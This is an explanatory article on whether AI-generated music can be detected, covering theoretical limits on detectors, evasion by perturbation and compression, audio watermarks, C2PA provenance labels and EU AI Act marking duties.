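Batra and colleagues, who built the CLAM detector, make the same argument about their own work, writing that any detector faces a "continuous risk of obsolescence" as new generators leave different and subtler traces. Cyanite, a music-analysis company, goes further, stating on a page updated in May 2026 that no detection system can reliably identify all AI-generated music. The page gives no test results, but detectors' poor results on unseen generators are consistent with the claim.

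Other researchers treat the same facts as a maintenance problem. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* accepts that each new generator requires retraining but calls this inexpensive. Its design already handles changes of speed. Liu and colleagues point out that several spectrogram networks often exceeded 95% balanced accuracy on generators left out of training. But the same networks wrongly flagged 20% to 72% of old human recordings.

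The practical argument therefore shows that detectors will always have gaps, but not that the gaps must grow. Their size depends on how quickly developers notice a new generator and collect its output. Afchar and colleagues also question relying so heavily on detection, which they call a form of "techno-solutionism", and suggest that regulating the companies that build generators might work better.

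### A limit on every possible detector

The mathematical argument covers even detectors that nobody has built yet. It treats human-made music as a probability distribution, in which every possible recording has some chance of turning up, and AI-generated music as another. The total variation distance (TV) between them is the largest possible gap between the probabilities that they give to the same set of recordings. If $H$ is the human distribution, $M$ the generated one and $A$ any set of recordings,

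$$\mathrm{TV} = \max_A\,[M(A) - H(A)] = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |M(x) - H(x)|$$

TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no recording could come from both. For example, suppose that there are only three kinds of recording:

| Kind of recording | Share of human music | Share of AI music |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% |
| B | 30% | 35% |
| C | 20% | 25% |

The differences are 10, 5 and 5 points, and half their sum is 10 points, so TV is 0.1. The best rule flags kinds B and C. It catches 60% of AI music and wrongly flags 50% of human music, a gap of exactly 10 points. No other rule can widen the gap, because every detector flags some set of recordings and TV is the largest gap for any set. A detector's recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$ must therefore satisfy

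$$r \le f + \mathrm{TV}$$

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUC, which equals the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate. The highest curve that the inequality allows starts at TV, rises in a straight line to 1 and stays there. The area under it gives

$$\mathrm{AUC} \le \int_0^{1-\mathrm{TV}} (f + \mathrm{TV})\,df + \mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

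For a TV of 0.1, the limit is $0.5 + 0.1 - 0.005 = 0.595$, little better than guessing. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the corresponding minimum error rate. With equal numbers of human and AI samples, even the best detector is wrong $\frac{1}{2}(1-\mathrm{TV})$ of the time, which is 45% here.

The theorem holds for any two distributions, including distributions of music. But the pessimistic conclusion also requires TV to shrink as generators improve. Sadasivan and colleagues support this with simulated data and estimates for language models, and they acknowledge that TV is difficult to estimate from a limited sample.

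A streaming platform would have trouble detecting AI music long before TV fell to 0.1. Suppose the best detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for human music and one for AI music, and TV is 0.9. The detector's AUC is 0.99. If the platform sets the threshold to flag 1 in 10,000 human tracks, the detector catches only a third of the AI tracks.

### Collecting more evidence

The usual reply is that a detector can look at more than one sample. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a social media account with many posts, either all written by a person or all written by a bot. In the three-kinds example, 50% of human recordings and 60% of AI recordings are of kind B or C. Among 1,000 independent recordings from one source, about 500 should be of these kinds if the source is human and about 600 if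 it is AI, so a detector can count them and flag the source if there are more than 550.

The chance that the count ends up on the wrong side of the midpoint is at most $e^{-n\,\mathrm{TV}^2/2}$ for either source, where $n$ is the number of samples. The distance between whole collections of $n$ samples is therefore

$$\mathrm{TV}_n \ge 1 - 2e^{-n\,\mathrm{TV}^2/2}$$

With a TV of 0.1 and 1,000 samples, this is at least 0.987. If TV were ten times smaller, the same guarantee would take 100 times as many samples.

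Chakraborty and colleagues assume, not quite correctly, that the best detector always reaches the AUC limit. In the three-kinds example the limit is 0.595, but the best detector reaches only 0.553. Their conclusion still holds because the best AUC is always at least $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$, and this lower bound is 0.993 for the 1,000 samples.

In one experiment, giving a simple text classifier two passages instead of one raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a second independent passage should raise the AUC to only about 0.81. The researchers built the pairs from a limited set of passages, so the same passage may have appeared in both the training and test data.

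Schnell sees no contradiction between the limit and the reply. The limit applies to a fixed amount of evidence, and the reply applies when there is more. Extra evidence cannot make the best detector worse, but it reduces the error towards zero only if later samples keep adding new information about the source.

#### One song is not a thousand samples

The segments of a song are not independent, because they share a singer, a mix and usually a repeated chorus. A second theorem by Chakraborty and colleagues covers dependent samples, with $\rho$ measuring how strongly each sample depends on the earlier ones, from 0 (not at all) to 1. If all the samples come from one song, the theorem gives a guarantee only when $\rho$ is below about half of TV, or 0.05 for a TV of 0.1. Even at $\rho = 0.02$, the guaranteed distance for 1,000 segments is only 0.34. A song built on a loop probably has much stronger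 dependence, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing, however long the song is.

Songs are also too short. The human songs in SONICS average 208 seconds, or 260 of the 0.8-second segments that Afchar and colleagues used. Even if those segments were independent, the first formula would guarantee a distance of only 0.45.

In the MUSEBENCH results, the peak detector's balanced accuracy rose from 97.6% on ten-second excerpts to 99.1% on 30-second ones. Three independent ten-second excerpts would have raised it to about 99.97%, again assuming bell curves. The actual gain was equivalent to using about 1.4 independent excerpts. This crude estimate suggests that a longer excerpt adds far less evidence than its length implies.

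An uploader's account is a better source of repeated evidence. Individual streams earn little, so someone running a fraud scheme is likely to need many tracks, and a platform could judge them together. But pooling tracks can also compound a detector's errors. If it tends to flag darkwave, each new song by a darkwave producer seems to confirm the false accusation. Schnell warns that human writing has a family of distributions rather than a single one, and the same surely applies to music. A detector therefore has to separate AI music from each musician's work, not just from the average.

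### Does better sound bring the distance down?

A language model that writes more like people leaves fewer differences to detect in its text. Audio is different because a recording contains much that nobody hears. If every generated track had a faint tone that no human recording contained, the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of recording would be 1, even if listeners could not tell them apart. The Ipsos listening test, which 97% of participants failed, therefore shows only that most people are poor at detecting generated music by ear.

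A detector's recall minus its false positive rate can never exceed the total variation distance (TV) between the AI and human tracks it is tested on. On the main MUSEBENCH test, the peak detector caught 97.2% of AI tracks and flagged 2.0% of human ones, so TV between the two collections was at least 0.95. Some of that distance may come from file formats rather than generation.

A detector's failure does not show that the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated music is small. For speed-changed Suno v5 tracks, the older peak detector had an AUC of 0.817 and the speed-invariant one 0.997, so the audio still contained evidence that the older detector could not use.

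There is also reason to expect a large total variation distance (TV) between human and generated music for any generator that works from compact codes. At 3 kilobits per second, the codes for a 30-second clip take up 90,000 bits, compared with 42 million for uncompressed CD audio. Unless the decoder adds randomness, it can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible recordings, and a human recording will almost never match one of them exactly. In principle, the two distributions would therefore barely overlap, however good the music sounds. In practice, a detector would need access to the decoder, and later editing would make the match less exact.

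Generator makers could still remove particular traces. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* showed that upsampling peaks come from the decoder's architecture, so a maker could weaken them by changing the design, even if the change did not improve the sound. The peak detector would then fail, but other traces would remain, since networks whose spectrograms are too coarse to show individual peaks also detect AI music.

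Applying the same edit to human and AI music can't increase the total variation distance (TV) between them, but it can reduce it permanently. A change of speed keeps nearly all the information, so a better detector can recover from it. Lossy compression discards detail, and no detector can recover evidence that is no longer in the file. This is the pessimists' strongest argument, especially for short excerpts that have gone through several rounds of editing.

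TV can also fall because human music changes. Human recordings that producers have run through separation networks can already contain upsampling peaks. If music apps began to store songs with neural codecs, ordinary recordings would carry decoder traces too. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* describes the boundary between human and AI music as "increasingly porous", and Cros Vila and colleagues call for more care in defining "AI music". Even perfect detection of the traces would not resolve disagreement about which tracks count as AI music.

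### What each side needs

Companies that make generators have little reason to remove traces their customers cannot hear. They do have reason to remove audible tones, and redesigning a decoder for better sound may also remove its spectral peaks. Bans by distributors could change these incentives, because customers who want to release their songs would then value output that passes as human. But a company with licences from record labels might prefer its music to be recognisable, particularly if distributors block only the output of unlicensed generators.

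Platforms want to detect AI music because of fraud and because their users want to know. In the November 2026 survey by Deezer and Ipsos, 80% of people wanted labels on all AI music, including songs made only partly with AI. Among streaming users, 72% wanted to know when a service recommends fully AI-generated music. Licence fees also give a company a reason to keep its detector up to date. Reuters reported that Deezer licenses its detection technology to others in the music industry, including the French royalty society Sacem (Terroy (2026), in *Deezer launches free AI music detector for users of major streaming platforms*).

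A platform can get samples from a new generator by using the service, and retraining the detector on them takes little computing power. Uploaded tracks also stay in the catalogue, so a platform that updates its detector in March can rescan what it accepted in January. Someone hiding a track's origin therefore has to get past the current detector and all the later ones. Rescanning doesn't recover royalties the platform has already paid, though, so a quick fraud scheme can still make money.

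People who try to evade detection have a large advantage because they need only one version of a track to pass. How hard this is depends on their access to the detector. Liu and colleagues computed small changes to AI tracks that were meant to evade two networks whose workings they knew. Those networks missed 92.4% and 88.1% of the altered tracks, while networks that use spectrograms missed only 9–12%. The commercial Ircam Amplify detector missed 79.4% even though its workings were secret, compared with 46.2% when random noise was added instead, but this test used only 300 tracks for each kind of change.

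#### Free detectors and casual users

A free public detector provides some of this access, because anyone can check whether an altered track still gets flagged. If a detector catches 95% of altered versions and the results are independent, someone who checks 20 versions has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes. Deezer's free tool slows this down because it scans only playlists, so a track has to be on a streaming service first. A tool that accepts uploaded files gives an answer before release.

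Restricting access also hurts musicians, who use public tools to find out whether a distributor might flag their songs, and outside researchers, who need access to measure error rates. Afchar and colleagues criticise closed commercial detectors for preventing rigorous study. A platform could offer one detector to the public and use a different one for its own decisions, but then it could still flag a song that had passed the public tool.

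Many people who upload AI music may not be trying to hide it, and detection remains useful even if it fails against those who are. For example, if a detector catches 99% of 900 AI tracks from casual users and 20% of 100 from people trying to evade it, it catches 91% of the total, but 80 of the 89 tracks it misses come from the second group.

This matters most for fraud, where the uploaders have money at stake. Most streams of fully AI-generated tracks on Deezer are fraudulent, so a detector could catch most AI uploads and still miss much of the fraud. Platforms can also look in the listening data for bots and fake accounts, which changing the audio does not hide.

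## Watermarks and provenance labels

A company that makes a music generator can deliberately mark its output by adding a faint signal to the sound, called a watermark, or by storing a signed record in the file alongside the audio. Upsampling peaks are a side effect of a decoder's design and can move or fade when engineers change it. A watermark can stay the same from one version of a generator to the next, so the software that reads it needs no retraining. The company also chooses the watermark's strength and can calculate how often the software will detect it by chance in unmarked music.

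### How an audio watermark works

One established method is spread spectrum. Digimarc's commercial system uses it, according to Serra, Araz and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content*, a study for the European Commission. The method starts with a secret key, from which software produces a long, random-looking sequence $w[n]$ of +1s and −1s. To embed one bit, $b = +1$ or $-1$, the software adds this sequence to the music $x[n]$ at a low strength $a$:

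$$y[n] = x[n] + a\,b\,w[n]$$

To read the bit, software with the same key multiplies the audio by the sequence and adds up the products. Since $w[n]^2$ is always 1, the total over $N$ samples is

$$\sum_n y[n]\,w[n] = a\,b\,N + \sum_n x[n]\,w[n]$$

The first term grows in proportion to $N$. In the second, the random signs make the music mostly cancel, leaving a remainder of about $\sigma\sqrt{N}$, where $\sigma$ is the music's typical amplitude. If the sequence has 1% of that amplitude, then over 30 seconds at 44.1 kHz the first term is 11.5 times the typical remainder. Software that reports a mark whenever the total exceeds half the first term will wrongly report one in about one in 220 million unmarked excerpts.

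This estimate holds for any kind of music because the randomness comes from the key, so a darkwave producer is no more likely to be falsely flagged than a folk singer. Trained detectors offer no such assurance, and most of those in the MUSEBENCH tests flagged far more human music when it came from an unfamiliar source.

The sequence has to line up with the audio sample by sample. If someone changes the song's speed, the signs no longer match and the mark's term becomes indistinguishable from the remainder. The software can search for the right alignment, but each position it tries adds another chance of a false alarm. Trying a million positions would raise the false-alarm rate in the example from 1 in 220 million to roughly 1 in 220.

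Longer messages also weaken the mark. If 32 bits share the same 30 seconds, each gets about 0.94 seconds, its term is only twice the typical remainder, and the software misreads about 2% of the bits. A stronger mark would fix this but might become audible. Serra and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between message length, robustness and audibility, and the balance has to be chosen for each application.

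Newer watermarks use two neural networks trained together, one to embed a message and the other to recover it, as *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) explains. Training rewards them for keeping the mark inaudible and for reading it correctly after compression, filtering or other edits, so the embedding network learns to put the message where it survives. AudioSeal, from Meta, works this way and repeats a 32-bit message throughout the audio. Audiowmark, an open-source program built on traditional signal processing, uses 128 bits.

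### Matching bits by chance

If unmarked audio yields random bits, the chance that all 32 bits match a particular message is $1/2^{32}$, or about one in 4.3 billion. A service that checked 90,000 human-made tracks a day would get one false match every 130 years on average.

Requiring a perfect match is impractical, because editing corrupts some of the bits. Chen and colleagues, who developed the WavMark watermark, found in 2023 that Audiowmark misread about 3% of bits in unedited audio and 14% after common edits, as Serra and colleagues report. WavMark misread about 0.5% after similar edits. The table shows what a 14% error rate does under different matching rules, assuming that the errors are independent:

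| Bits that must match | Unmarked tracks that pass by chance | Marked tracks recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 32 of 32 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 0.8% |
| 28 of 32 | 1 in 104,000 | 53% |
| 26 of 32 | 1 in 3,700 | 85% |
| 96 of 128 | 1 in 156 million | over 99.9% |

The 128-bit message does far better on both counts because a quarter of its bits can be wrong without making an accidental match likely.

Giving every customer a different message increases the risk of a false match. If a company has issued a million 32-bit messages, about 1 in 4,300 unmarked tracks will match one of them exactly. The rate can be higher if the messages aren't chosen at random, because a neural network may favour certain bit patterns, such as 32 zeros, when it processes unmarked music.

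None of these figures covers forgery. Someone who can embed a company's mark could put it into a human recording and get an innocent musician flagged. Serra and colleagues note that research on attacks usually considers only the removal of marks. They suggest keeping the tool that embeds the mark private and publishing only the tool that reads it.

### Tests after compression

Ordinary compression does little harm to good watermarks. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) compared three learned watermarks: AudioSeal, WavMark and its own DeltaMark. The table gives the percentage of watermarked audio that each system detected, with the false positive rate in brackets where it was above zero. The paper tested DAC at three bitrates, and the table includes the highest and lowest.

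| Processing | DeltaMark | AudioSeal | WavMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3, 32 kbps | 100 (0.6) | 100 | 96.7 |
| AAC, 64 kbps | 100 (1.0) | 100 | 100 |
| DAC, highest bitrate | 99.5 (0.4) | 91.0 | 0 |
| DAC, lowest bitrate | 96.5 (0.3) | 55.2 | 0 |

Accidental traces are more fragile, since low-bitrate MP3 compression hid many Encodec copies from the six-layer network of Afchar and colleagues.

Neural codecs damage watermarks more than MP3 does because they rebuild the sound from compact codes, and a good compressor discards inaudible patterns. DeltaMark and AudioSeal were both trained with Encodec, which may explain why their watermarks survived DAC better. But even DeltaMark's watermark was recognised in only 6.9% of cases after a codec called TiCodec. A song that passes through a neural codec may therefore lose its watermark, although the codec's decoder adds traces that a detector could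 find.

Learned marks do not always achieve the theoretical false positive rate. DeltaMark's rate was 0.6%, at which a service that receives 90,000 human tracks a day would wrongly flag 540 of them. That is far more than Deezer reports for its detector, which doesn't need a mark. AudioSeal's measured rate was 0%, but it would take a very large test to confirm that its true rate is close to the theoretical one.

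*NeuMark* (2026), which builds its watermark around a speech codec, also found that older watermarks held up well against ordinary processing but badly against neural codecs. Every method it compared had difficulty with changes of speed, because they disturb the timing that the detector relies on.

Someone determined enough can remove a watermark, whether a neural network or an engineer designed it. Serra and colleagues recall an old motto of the field, "Keep Honest People Honest", which sets a lower standard than cryptography does. A watermark that meets this standard may be enough to identify most casual uploads, but not those of a fraud operation.

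### What music generators do now

Google puts its SynthID watermark in every output of Lyria 3 and Lyria 3 Pro, according to Google's *Lyria 3 Pro*. PPC Land's *Google's Lyria 3.5 puts full-length AI songs in Gemini and the API* reports that the newer Lyria 3.5 adds it too. The watermark could help platforms that rely on the peak detector, which missed nearly all of Lyria RealTime's tracks when it had no examples to learn from. However, the compression tests above did not include SynthID, so they don't show how well it survives.

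Google is no longer the only company using SynthID. OpenAI's public checker accepts audio files and looks for a SynthID watermark or a signed record associated with OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT Images*. A shared technology makes checking easier, but a platform may still have to submit each upload to each company's service. Serra and colleagues describe a separate, proprietary detector for every provider as the worst case for interoperability.

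Suno's chief executive, Shulman (2026), wrote in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* on 6 August 2026 that the company would adopt audio watermarking and fingerprinting "in the coming weeks" to help distributors fight fraud and misuse. Fingerprinting here means catalogue matching: if Suno kept a compact summary of every song it generated, a distributor could compare uploads with that collection. Unlike a watermark, this could also cover songs that customers downloaded years ago, provided Suno still has them. It would not identify songs from other companies.

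### Signed labels and Suno Credentials

Suno has already begun to attach signed labels, which it calls Suno Credentials, to the songs people download. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A C2PA label takes four steps to make and check:

1. The generator writes a record, called a manifest, stating for example that an AI system made the file.
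2. It computes a hash of the audio data, a short number that changes completely if even one byte changes, and adds it to the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key that only the company holds.
4. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, then recompute the hash to confirm that the audio is unchanged.

Forging the signature without the private key is practically impossible. C2PA (2025) explains that the check can also establish whether the signer is on a list of trusted organisations, which is separate from whether the file is intact. But a valid signature shows only who signed the record, so it would still be valid if a trusted signer attached a false statement.

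Anyone can upload a file to Suno's checker or paste a link to one, and developers can do the same through a free interface. The checker returns one of three results: verified as Suno, no Suno provenance found, or inconclusive. Suno says the tool is "not a general purpose AI detector" and covers only songs downloaded since the labels began.

Suno also claims that "the label travels with the file wherever it's shared." This is true only while the file is unchanged. When a musician opens a song in editing software and exports it, the software writes a new file, usually without the manifest unless it supports C2PA. Copying the old manifest into the new file would not help, because its hash would not match the new audio data. Converting the song to another format breaks the label in the same way, even if nobody can hear a difference. Serra and colleagues conclude that signed metadata is good at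 revealing changes to a file but poor at surviving them. Software that supports C2PA can write a new signed record that includes the editing history, but every program that edits or converts the file has to do this.

A missing label is weak evidence that a song is human-made. Suppose 44% of uploads are AI-generated, 30% of those still have a label when they arrive, and no human track has one. A missing label then lowers the probability that a song is AI-generated only from 44% to 35%, whereas a valid label makes it almost certain that the song is AI-generated.

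A missing label can also count against human musicians. The World Privacy Forum warns that missing C2PA metadata can lower trust in a file. Most older recordings have no such metadata, and many musicians have no software that creates it.

### Legal duties in December 2026

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as AI-generated. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for those already on the market. Companies outside the EU must comply if people use their output there. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

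The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Serra and colleagues found that no single technology meets all four requirements. They recommend combining signed metadata with watermarks, and using detectors for content that has no mark. The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, also asks signatories for both signed metadata and imperceptible watermarks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Suno Credentials meet the first request, and the watermark that Shulman promised would meet the second. Companies that do not sign the code have to show by other means that they comply.

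凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) reports that common technical standards are not ready, so companies still do not know exactly how to mark content in some situations. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and Poland's was the first in the EU to open, on 28 October.

The law exempts AI tools that only assist with standard editing. Serra and colleagues give noise reduction, equalisation and added reverberation as examples, but find the boundary unclear. Generating a new drum part for a human song presumably goes beyond standard editing, while repairing a damaged recording might not.

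Article 50 requires businesses and professionals who use AI to disclose deepfakes, but it does not require a visible label on every AI-generated song. The European Commission defines deepfakes as content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A song with a cloned celebrity voice fits that definition. An invented singer is less clear, because the Commission's guidelines extend "existing" to people who could plausibly exist. For evidently artistic works, the disclosure must not spoil the audience's enjoyment. People who use AI privately do not have to disclose deepfakes.

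The article places its duties on those who provide or use AI systems, so hosting uploads does not by itself oblige a streaming service to search them for marks. Streaming services largely set their own labelling policies. Spotify, for example, announced an "AI Personas" label for artist profiles created with AI and asked artists to disclose whether they are human (Carman, 2026, *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI*). California also has an AI Transparency Act, which *Signed by the Machine* (Forrest and Caravello) discusses alongside the EU rules.

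### Songs without a mark

The EU does not require labels on AI-generated content from before 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market then had four more months to comply. Suno Credentials do not cover earlier downloads either. Streaming catalogues will therefore contain years of unmarked AI-generated songs, which can be identified only by detectors or by a match with a generator's own records.

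Watermarking has another gap with open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. AudioSeal and Audiowmark add their marks after the music is finished, so a person running MusicGen on a home computer can skip that step. Developers can build a mark into the model itself, but anyone who has the model can modify it and may remove the mark.

Mixing generated parts with human ones weakens a watermark but doesn't necessarily hide it. In the spread-spectrum example, if the marked audio is a drum part that supplies 30% of a song's energy, the mark's term over 30 seconds falls from 11.5 to 6.3 times the typical remainder. Over three minutes, it is about 15 times the remainder. A watermark could therefore reveal AI drums in a song that an ordinary detector labels human, as long as nobody has changed the drums' speed to fit the song. It would not show how much of the song is AI-generated.

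Some companies will not mark their output, either because they ignore the law or because they have no users in places that require marking. If distributors took a missing mark as proof that a person made the track, these companies' customers would have an advantage over customers of Suno and Google.
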